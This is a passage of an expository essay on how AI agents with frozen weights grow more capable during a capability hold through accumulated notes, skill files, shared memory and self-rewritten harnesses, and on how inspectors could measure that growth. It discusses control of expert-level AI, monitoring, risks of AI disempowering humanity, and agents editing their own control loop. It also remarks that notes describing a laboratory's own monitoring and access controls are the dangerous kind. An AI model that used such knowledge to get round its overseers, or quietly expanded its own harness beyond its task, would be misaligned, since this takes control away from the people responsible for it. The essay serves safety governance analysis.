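# Capability growth from accumulated tools and memory in AI agents with frozen weights

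## What a capability hold is and what can still change during one

A capability hold is a commitment or rule to keep AI capability at or below a chosen level for a time, while existing AI systems stay in use. Several proposals for developing AI safely include one. In a typical proposal, companies stop training stronger models at an agreed point and use their existing models for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A hold could last a few months at a single company or a decade across several countries.

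During a hold, the models still write notes, procedures, software and documentation that later copies of the same models can use. The whole system may therefore get better at its work even though nobody has trained anything since the hold began. Understanding exactly what a hold keeps fixed requires a rough picture of how these systems fit together.

### Weights, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network whose weights, usually many billions of numbers, determine how it responds to an input. During training, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through the network and later adds feedback on its answers, while an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each step. When the developer puts the model to use, the weights are normally frozen. Every copy then runs on the same weights, and the tasks it performs don't change them.

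Frozen weights are a handicap for an agent that does the same sort of job every day. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on giving such agents a memory, describes how an agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a paper on AI progress that comes from outside the model, current language models are largely static because continually updating a network often makes it worse at old tasks while it learns new ones ("catastrophic forgetting").

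A model can take into account only the text in its context window at one time, and long jobs exceed the window's fixed limit. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes some standard remedies. The model can summarize the window and continue from the summary, or it can save text to files that a later session opens, which allows "learning across sessions". Both methods require guessing which details will matter later, and the guess can be wrong.

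An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it uses a tool, gets the result back and acts again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight, and includes creating files and delegating tasks to other agents among their actions. It also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. The distinction matters because promising a hold on models is different from promising a hold on systems.

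The harness is the software that surrounds the model and supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. (Anthropic uses the word for the loop alone, and treats the log of past events and the workspace where the agent runs code as separate parts.) Changing the harness can change what a model gets done even when its weights stay the same. For example, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as its context window filled, so they had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were unnecessary. In another post, Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects how well agents handle long coding jobs.

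Accumulated state is everything an agent system keeps from past work outside the weights, including notes, rules, documentation, code and results. The related term "continual learning" is ambiguous. Broadly, it covers any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from experience in use, whether the change is stored in text or in weights. *Learning on the Job* applies the term to a frozen model with an external memory, while *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* applies it to models whose parameters typically do change. Someone who proposes to ban "continual learning" during a hold could have either usage in mind, and the two bans would have very different effects.

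### Why stop at a useful level

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on AI risk in a personal capacity, says a core reason to have AI systems do much of the alignment research is that human researchers are few and slow. But an AI that is too weak cannot help much, and one strong enough to overpower the people in charge of it is dangerous to use. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith calls the range between these the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and defines it by two conditions. First, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to radically improve our ability to develop AI safely, judge its risks and restrain it, if people can elicit this capability. Second, those AIs cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

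The argument for a hold inside this zone assumes that the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, so it should slow down when the extra time is most useful. Before the zone, the extra months go mostly to slow human work. After it, the world has to work with AIs that could take over. Within it, each month of delay allows another month of AI research labour at tolerable risk. Carlsmith cautions that restraint may not be limited in this way, since early practice at slowing down could make later slowdowns easier, and that people who race ahead while promising to stop at the last moment deserve some suspicion. The zone might also not exist, or developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit or fail to get useful safety work out of the AIs while they are in it.

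Carlsmith defines both edges of the zone by what AIs can do in their actual surroundings, countermeasures included, and not by their weights. A system could therefore in principle move towards the dangerous edge with no training at all, if its tools and notes became good enough. Carlsmith's hope rests on a feedback loop in which safe AI labour improves safety, which then permits safe use of more capable AI labour. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that heavy reliance on restraint stalls this loop, because the more capable labour never arrives. Accumulated state might get the loop partly moving again, but it would do so by making the system more capable, which the hold was supposed to prevent.

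A far more detailed plan that includes a hold appeared in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 9 July 2026). The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments. Instead, the two countries agree on a ceiling for AI capability, verify each other's compliance and raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, when they stop raising it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gives the stopping point as "top-expert-dominating AI", which roughly means AI that is like human experts but cheaper and faster.

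Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the plan pauses at AIs on the level of top human geniuses. These AIs are close enough to present ones that present alignment methods, which more or less work, might more or less work on them too. If the methods fail, guarded data centres and constant monitoring can still contain AIs of this level, though they could not contain a superintelligence. Alexander speaks of roughly ten years of alignment research at the plateau (the scenario itself reaches superintelligence sooner than that, in 2040), and 80,000 Hours notes that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A very long pause has risks, however. Treaties decay, and Alexander estimates that a cheating country might hide 1.5% of its computing power, enough for a dangerous secret project after somewhat more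 than a decade.

These plans involve very large amounts of AI labour. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. A more modest estimate from an online forum assumes 3 million AI labour-years per calendar year, copies running at 50 times human speed, and a fifth of the effort going to alignment. On those assumptions, the AIs would do as much alignment work in two months as 10,000 top experts would do in about eight years. The estimate holds capability fixed, so it treats an hour of AI labour at the end as worth the same as an hour at the beginning. Good notes and tools could make the later hours worth more, while a build-up of bad notes could make them worth less.

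### The same labour can advance capabilities

Not everyone who favours a pause wants it at this level. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, points out that an AI smart enough to accelerate safety work is also smart enough to accelerate capabilities work. Dickens thinks it will probably be better at capabilities work, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to be unusually good at tasks with measurable results. Illicit research also becomes much harder to catch if work that once took a team of PhDs now takes one person in a garage with a good model. Dickens adds that human-level AI will be so profitable that stopping there will be painful, though he allows that public anger over mass unemployment might outweigh the profits.

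A capability hold is meant to separate the use of AIs for safety research from their use for capability research. Carlsmith grants that AIs in the sweet spot could probably drive rapid capability progress if people applied them to it. The hold forbids that use but lets safety research continue, giving it time that it would not have had in a race. This argument seems right about anything that somebody has to decide to do, such as training a successor model, but it is less convincing about by-products of safety research. For example, an agent that studies deception in small models may need a faster way to run experiments, so it writes, tests and documents a tool for this. The tool will also be useful for almost any kind of machine-learning research, even though nobody set out to advance capabilities.

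The plans also can't avoid this by switching the AIs off. Carlsmith notes that restraint meant to buy time for automated alignment research must still provide access to AIs of the relevant level and enough computing power to run them. The AI population can also grow during a hold, and in Plan A it doubles once or twice a year. Research on algorithms is hard to police too. Carlsmith quotes an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. More copies and better training methods are serious difficulties for a hold, but they are separate from accumulated state, whose effect is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed.

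### An invented laboratory, day 0 to day 180

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory stops training on day 0. For the next 180 days it runs 1,000 copies of one model on alignment research, without buying new chips or adding copies. On day 180 an inspector compares the weights with a record from day 0 and finds them identical.

The inspector also finds 40,000 notes, 600 skill files, a tested code library and its documentation. A skill file is a written procedure, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task requires it. The copies produced all this at an unhurried pace. In 180,000 combined days of work, they averaged one note for every 4.5 days of a single copy's work and one skill file for every 300 days.

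Suppose that on day 4 an agent spends most of a session working out why an experiment keeps failing. It finds that two software packages number the layers of a network differently, and it writes a note about this. On day 150, another copy of the agent gets a similar experiment. The harness finds the note and places it in the context window, a step called retrieval, so the second copy doesn't have to work out the cause itself. If its memory store (the files or database where the agents keep such notes) were empty, the second copy might well spend most of a session on the same problem.

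So the day-180 model with an empty store is the same as the day-0 model. Anything the system has gained is in files, which the laboratory could delete, copy, or give to a different model. The gain may be small despite the forty thousand notes, since some of them will be duplicates, wrong, or about software the laboratory has since replaced.

An official who could examine only the weights would conclude that nothing had happened for six months, but a researcher who gave the system the same job on day 0 and day 180 might disagree. Is the system more capable on day 180 than it was on day 0, and if so, has the laboratory broken its hold?

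## How agents accumulate memory, skills and tools without changing their weights

### Levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, offer a scheme that sorts AI systems by what experience can change in them.

A frozen system keeps nothing from one query to the next. This is stricter than having frozen weights, because the system can't even remember the current conversation. A system with in-context learning uses earlier turns while they stay in its context window, and loses them when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store, such as chatbot memory or skill files, that the system writes to and can read in later sessions. In parameter-based learning, experience changes the system's parameters, such as its weights. A system can combine several of these kinds of learning.

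In the scheme's notation, a system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the query, z is the system's internal state, and the dot stands for any output it could produce. After each turn, the system computes a new z from the old one, the query, its own output and any feedback. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the same query always gives the same distribution of outputs.

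The state z includes memories and other stored material as well as the weights, so agents with identical weights can give different answers to the same question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also class changes to an agent's architecture as parameter-based learning, because their "parameters" include how a system connects its models. An agent that rewrites its own control loop therefore belongs at the same level as one that retrains its neural network. The boundary with storage-based learning is not very sharp. They class agents that edit files as storage-based, but some retrieval systems update their search index over time, and they class that part as parameter-based.

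### The loop, step by step

Storage-based learning repeats a loop. An agent acts on a task, receives feedback, draws a lesson and stores it. A later agent retrieves the lesson, and eventually someone has to revise or delete it.

The feedback may be a test result, a correction from a person or a grade from another model, and much depends on its quality. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined the memories that a system called ReasoningBank built up while doing tasks on a shopping website, where a model judged which attempts had succeeded. Of the attempts the model labelled successful, 53% had failed when the agent ran on Gemini and 60% when it ran on GPT, so the stored advice on how to succeed came largely from failed attempts.

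Distilling a lesson mostly means deciding what to leave out. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), the model stores a rule only if the agent made an identifiable decision, an observed result links that decision to progress or to avoiding an error, and the rule stays useful without the original task's names, values and code. It stores nothing from an unexplained failure. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), the model writes each lesson on one line, with the situation, the action and, optionally, the reason.

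It is harder to decide how many conditions a rule should carry. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent that succeeds must save the one decisive rule, without exceptions it did not verify, on the grounds that hedged rules "do not survive the next conversation". If two situations look alike but need different actions, the agent writes a single rule with two branches. This approach seems sensible for customer requests with one correct outcome, but riskier for research, where the conditions on a finding may be most of its value. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a lesson until it loses its conditions and becomes too broad.

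Storage is simple. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a folder where it can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. When EvoLib, built by Xu and Sordoni's team, stores a new entry, it finds the most similar one already in the library and has the model merge the two if they serve the same purpose.

Retrieval can be almost as simple. With Anthropic's tool, a standing instruction requires the model to check the memory folder before doing anything else. A large store needs a search, usually by converting texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings. The system then picks the entries closest to the new task. Agents rely on what they retrieve, sometimes too much. On the web tasks in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, they mentioned stored memories 8 to 12 times per task on average. When a memory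 fitted the task only roughly, they might follow it instead of the current page and click needlessly or stop too early.

Revision matters because notes go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where something had changed since the agent's earlier experience. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a hand-written record of the earlier task, which ended by reading back the stored result to confirm it, succeeded 88% of the time. The record was just as outdated, but the agents copied the check. Of these agents, 84% read back their first change, compared with 30% of those with their own experience. A lesson that includes a check may do much less harm once it is wrong.

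Anthropic's documentation suggests periodically deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time. Some skill libraries also merge, repair or retire skills, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026). EvoLib keeps every entry but gives each a weight that affects how often the agent sees it. The weight depends largely on the difference between the logarithms of the average scores for attempts with and without the entry in the context window. An old entry loses weight as better ones appear, though the scores come from the model's own judgement of its work.

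### Four kinds of stored material

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides stored experience into cases, strategies and skills, from least to most processed. It puts written procedures and runnable code close together, but the table separates them to make it easier to think about a hold.

| Stored material | Example | What it saves the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past episodes | The full log of a failed run | Repeating the attempt to see what happens |
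| General rules and documentation | A line on how a package numbers layers | Working out the lesson from the log |
| Skill files | A procedure for setting up an experiment | Planning the steps |
| Executable tools and code libraries | A tested function that sets it up | Carrying out the steps one by one |

A log preserves details that nobody knew were important at the time, but it is long, and the next agent has to interpret it. A rule is short but may omit a detail that matters. An agent can run saved code without understanding the steps, which saves a lot of work as long as the code is correct.

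Code also takes more work to produce. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote its own tools for similar spreadsheets from different regional offices. On the first spreadsheet, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the job took 55% longer and used 16% more text because Codex had to write the tools first. The savings began with the second spreadsheet. After five, Codex had used about 110,000 fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) than it would have without the tools. The trial's two sets of figures give different overheads for the first task, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

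### Voyager and Memento-Skills

Executable skill libraries for language-model agents go back to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it on GPT-4, which they could query but not retrain. For each goal, GPT-4 writes a program, runs it in the game and gets back error messages and other feedback, for example that it needs two more planks to make a stick. It then revises the program. A second GPT-4 agent judges whether the program achieved the goal. If it did, Voyager adds the program to the library. If the program still fails after four rounds of revision, Voyager tries a different goal.

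Voyager indexes each program by an embedding of its description and retrieves the five closest matches for a new goal. GPT-4 can call these programs from the one it is writing, so it builds complicated skills from simpler ones.

The library can also help an agent that didn't write it. Wang and colleagues gave it to another agent, AutoGPT, and tested AutoGPT on four unfamiliar tasks in a new game world, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. The library mostly made Voyager itself faster. Voyager succeeded in eleven attempts without the library and all twelve with it, and it needed fewer rounds of prompting when it had the library.

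*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that both collects and repairs skills. Each skill is a folder containing a written specification, helper scripts and prompts. For each task, a router picks a skill from the library, the model acts on it, and a judge marks the answer. After a success, the system updates only the skill's success rate. After a failure, it saves a general tip for later tasks, and the model searches the full log for the skill most responsible. If that skill has been used enough times and its success rate has dropped below a threshold, the system creates a replacement or rebuilds the skill differently. Otherwise it patches the existing files. An optional safeguard runs the changed skill on a made-up test case and restores the old version if the test fails. Starting with five basic skills, the system built libraries of 41 skills on one benchmark and 235 on another.

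The paper gives the probability that the system takes action a in situation s as the sum, over all skills c in the memory M, of

μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c).

The first factor is the chance that the router picks skill c, and the second is the chance that the model then takes action a. Training fixed the second factor before deployment. After that, the system can learn only by changing the contents of M or how the router chooses among them.

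The router chooses skills using a small neural network, which the team trained to prefer skills that work over skills whose descriptions resemble the task. It chose a suitable skill 58% of the time, compared with 53% for an untuned network of the same kind and 29% for a keyword search. A hold on training would permit this step only if it froze the main language model alone rather than all weights. The judge compares the system's answers with the correct ones from the benchmark. Most open questions in alignment research have no known answers to compare against, so a laboratory's judge would have to work with weaker evidence.

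### Memory as a product

AI companies now sell products that do much of this. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced the memory folder in September 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* added memory stores that many agents can share. A company can give its agents read-only access to a common store, trace each memory to the agent and session that produced it, and roll the store back to an earlier version. Anthropic quotes a customer, Rakuten, as reporting 97% fewer first-pass errors, but doesn't explain what this was compared with.

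An agent that takes notes while it works sees only its own task, and over many sessions a shared memory store fills up with duplicates and contradictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled clean-up called "dreaming", which searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and workflows that several agents have arrived at separately. Customers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run reads a memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, and usually finishes within minutes or tens of minutes. It leaves the original store unchanged and writes a new one with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. If each of the invented laboratory's 1,000 copies ran one session a day, it would take 1,800 such runs to process all the transcripts.

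OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for a similar process in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of memory, in 2024, mostly saved things when a user asked it to. In 2025, a background process began to draw on past chats. The 2026 version also keeps entries current, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as one the user took in July. The process is mainly meant to help ChatGPT know the user better. Anthropic's version is better suited to a research laboratory because it can pass one agent's discovery on to all the others.

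### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Because a harness is software, an agent that can write software can rewrite its own harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the independent researcher Xu (2026) started with a 49-line harness that had a few sentences of instructions, a tool for running commands and a bare loop. In each of five rounds, a frozen model attempted 60 new tasks with the current harness. The same model, still running on that harness, then read the complete records of its attempts and edited the harness code. It also kept notes on which earlier edits had worked. In one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew to 430 lines, and two more rounds in a new domain brought it to 524. The model had added code to shorten long outputs, condense its own history and get an independent review of its work.

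Writing notes differs from editing the harness because a note has an effect only if the harness retrieves it and the model follows it. Harness code runs whether or not the model takes it into account, and it determines what the model sees. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish curating the entries in a memory store, which changes material that the model interprets, from editing the functions that manage the store, which changes the machinery. A better note might help with one sort of experiment, while a better retrieval function could change which of the laboratory's 40,000 notes every agent receives.

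The model that edits the harness also runs in it, so if Xu's model improves how it condenses its history, it can use that improvement the next time it edits the harness. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent that does tasks and the agent that modifies agents into a single program, all of which can be modified. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, at least in structure, but the modifications don't necessarily improve performance. Wei and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for gains that a comparison has established. In Xu's experiment, one of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended up with a harness that scored lower than the original 49-line harness.

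Designers usually restrict what the agent can change. Xu did not let the agent change the interface that calls the model and records its runs, and limited how many lines each round could add. In early trials without the line limit, the harness accumulated patterns that suited only individual tasks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model can propose only limited edits aimed at failures it has found, and the evaluator stays fixed. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), Shah found that modular edits that had to pass validation did better than rewrites of the whole harness.

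Such checks give weaker protection than one might expect. Wei and colleagues point out that small losses on old tasks can add up, so a hundred edits that each cost at most 0.1 percentage points might together cost ten. They also work out how large a measured gain must be before it is safe to accept an edit. With m fresh test tasks per round, K candidate edits per round, T rounds, and a probability of at most δ of accepting any harmful edit, the gain must exceed

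√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With one candidate per round, 100 rounds, δ = 5% and 1,000 fresh tasks per round, the formula requires an improvement of about 12 percentage points, which very few edits achieve. The formula covers the worst case, so a practical test could often require a smaller improvement. However, the guarantee requires new tasks every round, and Self-Harness reuses the same ones.

Wei and colleagues classify a self-edited harness as a change made while the model stays fixed, but under Pacchiardi and colleagues' scheme it can count as parameter-based learning, at the same level as retraining.

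### From a failed experiment to a shared library

In a busier version of the invented laboratory's story, the note that an agent wrote about layer numbering goes further.

On day 4 the agent tries to make a small model more honest by altering the activity in layer 12, which an earlier analysis has linked to deception, but the change has no effect. After most of a session, the agent finds that the analysis package counts the model's input stage as layer 0 and the editing package doesn't count it, so the agent has been altering the next layer instead. It saves a rule: WHEN you take a layer number from the analysis package to the editing package, THEN subtract one, and check that both packages return the same values for that layer.

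By day 20, thirty agents have retrieved the rule, and most of them have saved several hours. But each agent still has to notice that the rule applies and do the subtraction, and two have mistakenly subtracted twice. One agent therefore writes a script that converts the numbers, and tests it by comparing the packages' outputs on four small models. It stores the script and its test with a skill file that explains when to use them.

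On day 45, an update to the editing package changes its numbering to match the other package's, which makes the rule wrong. An agent that follows the rule but skips the check alters the wrong layer again. Another agent runs the script's test before starting, and the test fails. Within ten minutes, that agent has changed the script to look up the package version first, and it also adds a warning to the rule.

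On day 70 an agent needs to compare 300 alterations across ten models, so it builds a library that runs such experiments in bulk and calls the script internally. From then on, an agent can start all 300 with one command, without knowing that the packages ever disagreed. On day 100 a clean-up run deletes the rule because no agent has retrieved it for a month. A comment in the script is then the only explanation for the conversion.

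## What it means for a system to become more capable

Whether the invented laboratory's system is more capable on day 180 than on day 0 depends on which tasks an inspector tries and how much the system may spend on each one. Effective capability is what the whole system of model, harness and accumulated state can do on a stated range of tasks within a stated budget. For a model M in a harness H with accumulated state Z, it can be written as

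E(T, B) is the probability that the system (M, H, Z) completes a task using at most B, averaged over all tasks in the range T.

The budget B can be measured in money, time or tokens. During a hold on training, M is fixed but H and Z can still change, so E can rise or fall.

### The range and the budget

Suppose the inspector picks three sets of tasks that were equally hard for the system on day 0, and runs each set with a budget of $10 or $200 per task. These are invented results:

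| Tasks | $10, day 0 | $10, day 180 | $200, day 0 | $200, day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of tasks from the past 180 days | 50% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| New tasks, familiar software | 50% | 78% | 85% | 91% |
| New tasks, unfamiliar software | 50% | 57% | 85% | 86% |

The system has improved by between 1 and 40 percentage points, depending on which cell of the table is used, and all of these figures are correct. A laboratory that wanted to look compliant could report the figure in the bottom right corner, while a critic could report the one in the top left.

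METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of its spending x. An evaluator can fix the spending and compare scores, as in the table, or fix a score and compare the spending needed to reach it. On new tasks with familiar software, the day-0 system needed $200 per task to reach 85% and the day-180 system might need about $50, so the same improvement can be expressed as a fourfold saving. A score at one fixed budget is enough if the curve levels off early, but less useful if more spending keeps raising the score.

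Current agents often perform better when they can use more computing on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting capability as a function of the computing used.

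Whether humans or AI agents are more cost-effective can depend on the budget. METR (2026) defines an "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents. A hold "at human-expert level" therefore needs a stated budget as well as a list of tasks. Otherwise, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a system has reached that level.

### Five sources of a higher score

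Some notes only draw out ability that the model already had. For example, an agent might find that it makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its reasoning, and save that as advice. This is hard to tell apart from learning something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability can look just like an absent one in tests of what a model does.

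Other notes record facts about one codebase or database, such as the laboratory's rule about layer numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its factual knowledge, such as a memorized API key (a password that lets a program use a service), and from its "affordances", such as tools and permissions. An agent that gets the password to a larger computing cluster can do more than before, but it hasn't become any better at research.

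An agent's store may also contain answers to past tasks. If a task comes back unchanged, the agent can copy the old answer, like a student who has already seen the exam.

General procedures are closer to what people usually mean by skill. An agent in the laboratory might learn that when an experiment shows no effect, it should first check that its alteration changed something inside the model. This advice would have saved it most of a session on day 4, and it also applies to software that no agent there has used.

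Finally, the system may do the same work with fewer resources, which raises its score when the budget is tight. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the same model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points.

General procedures matter most when the concern is dangerous capability, because nobody can list in advance the tasks they will help with. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding system that assists a security researcher and becomes skilled in attack techniques as a side effect. Notes can also elicit an ability the model already had on day 0. Such an ability can be just as dangerous as a learned one, but its appearance mainly shows that the original tests were too weak.

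Local facts are usually harmless, unless they describe the laboratory's own monitoring and access controls. The danger of a stored answer depends on the problem it solves, so one working cyberattack could matter more than ten thousand solved spreadsheet problems. Lower cost can also extend what an agent can achieve, because a tenfold saving buys ten times as many attempts for the same money, and in AISI's tests larger budgets let agents finish harder tasks.

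### Four tests

An inspector can separate most of these sources with four tests. The system should be unable to write to its store during the tests, so that it doesn't learn from early tasks how to do later ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise propose pausing a system's learning at intervals to measure it.

To find where a gain came from, the inspector can copy the agent's store, empty the original and repeat the tasks. If the score falls back to its day-0 level, the gain came from the store. If it stays up, something else has changed, perhaps the harness or the tools. Removing one kind of material at a time (first the logs, then the skill files) shows more precisely which material produced the gain.

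On unseen tasks in the same setting, an agent's stored answers no longer help, but its local facts do. In the invented results at $10, the gain drops from 40 points on repeated tasks to 28 on new tasks with familiar software, so roughly 12 points of the gain came from stored answers.

**Tasks in a new setting.** With unfamiliar software the gain drops again, from 28 points to 7, which suggests that local facts supplied about 21 of the 28. Each set of tasks needs its own run with an empty store, because the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. How new the setting has to be is also a matter of judgement, since changes range from mild, such as different software in the same field, to severe, such as a different field.

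The versions with and without memory should have the same computing budget. Searching a store and reading notes uses tokens, so a system with memory may score higher just because it uses more of them. METR recommends counting all costs, including the cost of running experiments, and telling agents their budget in advance, since anyone would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

The inspector can then raise the spending limit for both versions. In the invented results, raising it to $200 shrinks the 7-point gain with unfamiliar software to 1 point. The model could already do nearly all of those tasks with enough money, and the store mostly made them cheaper.

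Building the store also took 180,000 days of agents' work in this example. Anyone judging whether the memory system was a good investment should count that work, but an inspector assessing what the system can do tomorrow should not, because the work is already done.

The tests cannot easily distinguish advice that draws out latent ability from a general procedure that the agents discovered, because both keep working on new tasks in a new setting. If a system that starts with an empty store and has a larger budget catches up, that is some evidence that the ability was latent, but the system might also have discovered the procedure on its own.

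### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains measured in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, because a ten-point gain on an easy benchmark may mean less than a two-point gain on a hard one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting such gains into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

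Their procedure starts with a model trained using compute C. An evaluator measures its score, adds an enhancement such as a tool or a better prompt, and measures again. The evaluator then estimates the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

g = C′ / C.

If g is 5, the enhanced model does as well on that benchmark as a model trained with five times the compute.

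Usually nobody has trained a model with exactly the right C′, so the evaluator has to interpolate. In one of the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, a model generated several solutions to a maths problem and a second model chose among them. Training the second model to check every step, and not only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. Using 200 times the training compute raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, then

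g = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The same calculation gives odd results for the invented laboratory. Suppose that ten times the training compute would add 14 points at $10 on each set of tasks. The store is then equivalent to 10^(7/14), or about 3 times the compute, on tasks with unfamiliar software. It is equivalent to 10^(28/14), or 100 times, on new tasks with familiar software, and 10^(40/14), or about 700 times, on repeated tasks. The last figure is so high mostly because extra training is a very bad way to learn what is in the laboratory's files, not because the laboratory has something like a model 700 times larger.

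Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results, without running experiments of their own, that most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20. Any fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they only cover models up to GPT-4.

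The method closest to a memory store let a model consult a large database of text while predicting the next word. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and the database beat one with 7.5 billion parameters and no database, a gain equivalent to having about 43 times as many parameters. The database made almost no difference on two of the other three datasets. The method also required some fine-tuning, so the weights were not strictly frozen.

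An agent built on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on a set of programming problems, which implies a gain above 10. But the agent used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single direct answer, so the comparison fails the matched-budget test.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure, g. A large g may mean that the enhancement is good, or only that more training doesn't help with that task. The gain can change with model size, and the gains from two enhancements probably don't multiply. For tasks that a bare model cannot attempt at all, such as playing Minecraft, g has no meaning. This problem affects most work by agents, so a fair estimate of the gain from accumulated state should compare an agent with a full store to larger agents with empty stores.

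Later work on training methods has moved away from describing a method's gain as a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the gain a function of compute, f(C), because a method that helps more at larger scale will seem to improve over the years as models grow, even if nobody has changed it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that depend on the amount of compute from those that don't.

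The closest later estimate for harnesses comes from a 2026 post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, which analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to two years of falling prices. On one benchmark, however, the same switch helped some models and hurt others, and specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The 100-fold figure measures the cost of running a model, so it can't be compared with the training-compute gains of 2023. The data were also too coarse to separate the effect of memory from that of the other parts of a harness.

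The 2023 paper's practical advice has held up better than its numbers. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and leaving a safety buffer for enhancements people invent later. During a long hold, the buffer would also have to cover any enhancements the agents add themselves.

### The calculator, the library and Otto's notebook

Someone might object that effective capability credits a model for tools and memory that aren't part of it, just as it would be wrong to say that a person who buys a calculator has become better at arithmetic.

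Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that tools can sometimes be part of their user's mind. They say that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

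They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but walks to 51st Street because his notebook mistakenly gives that address. Similarly, the laboratory's model has the same weights on day 0 and day 180 but different notes.

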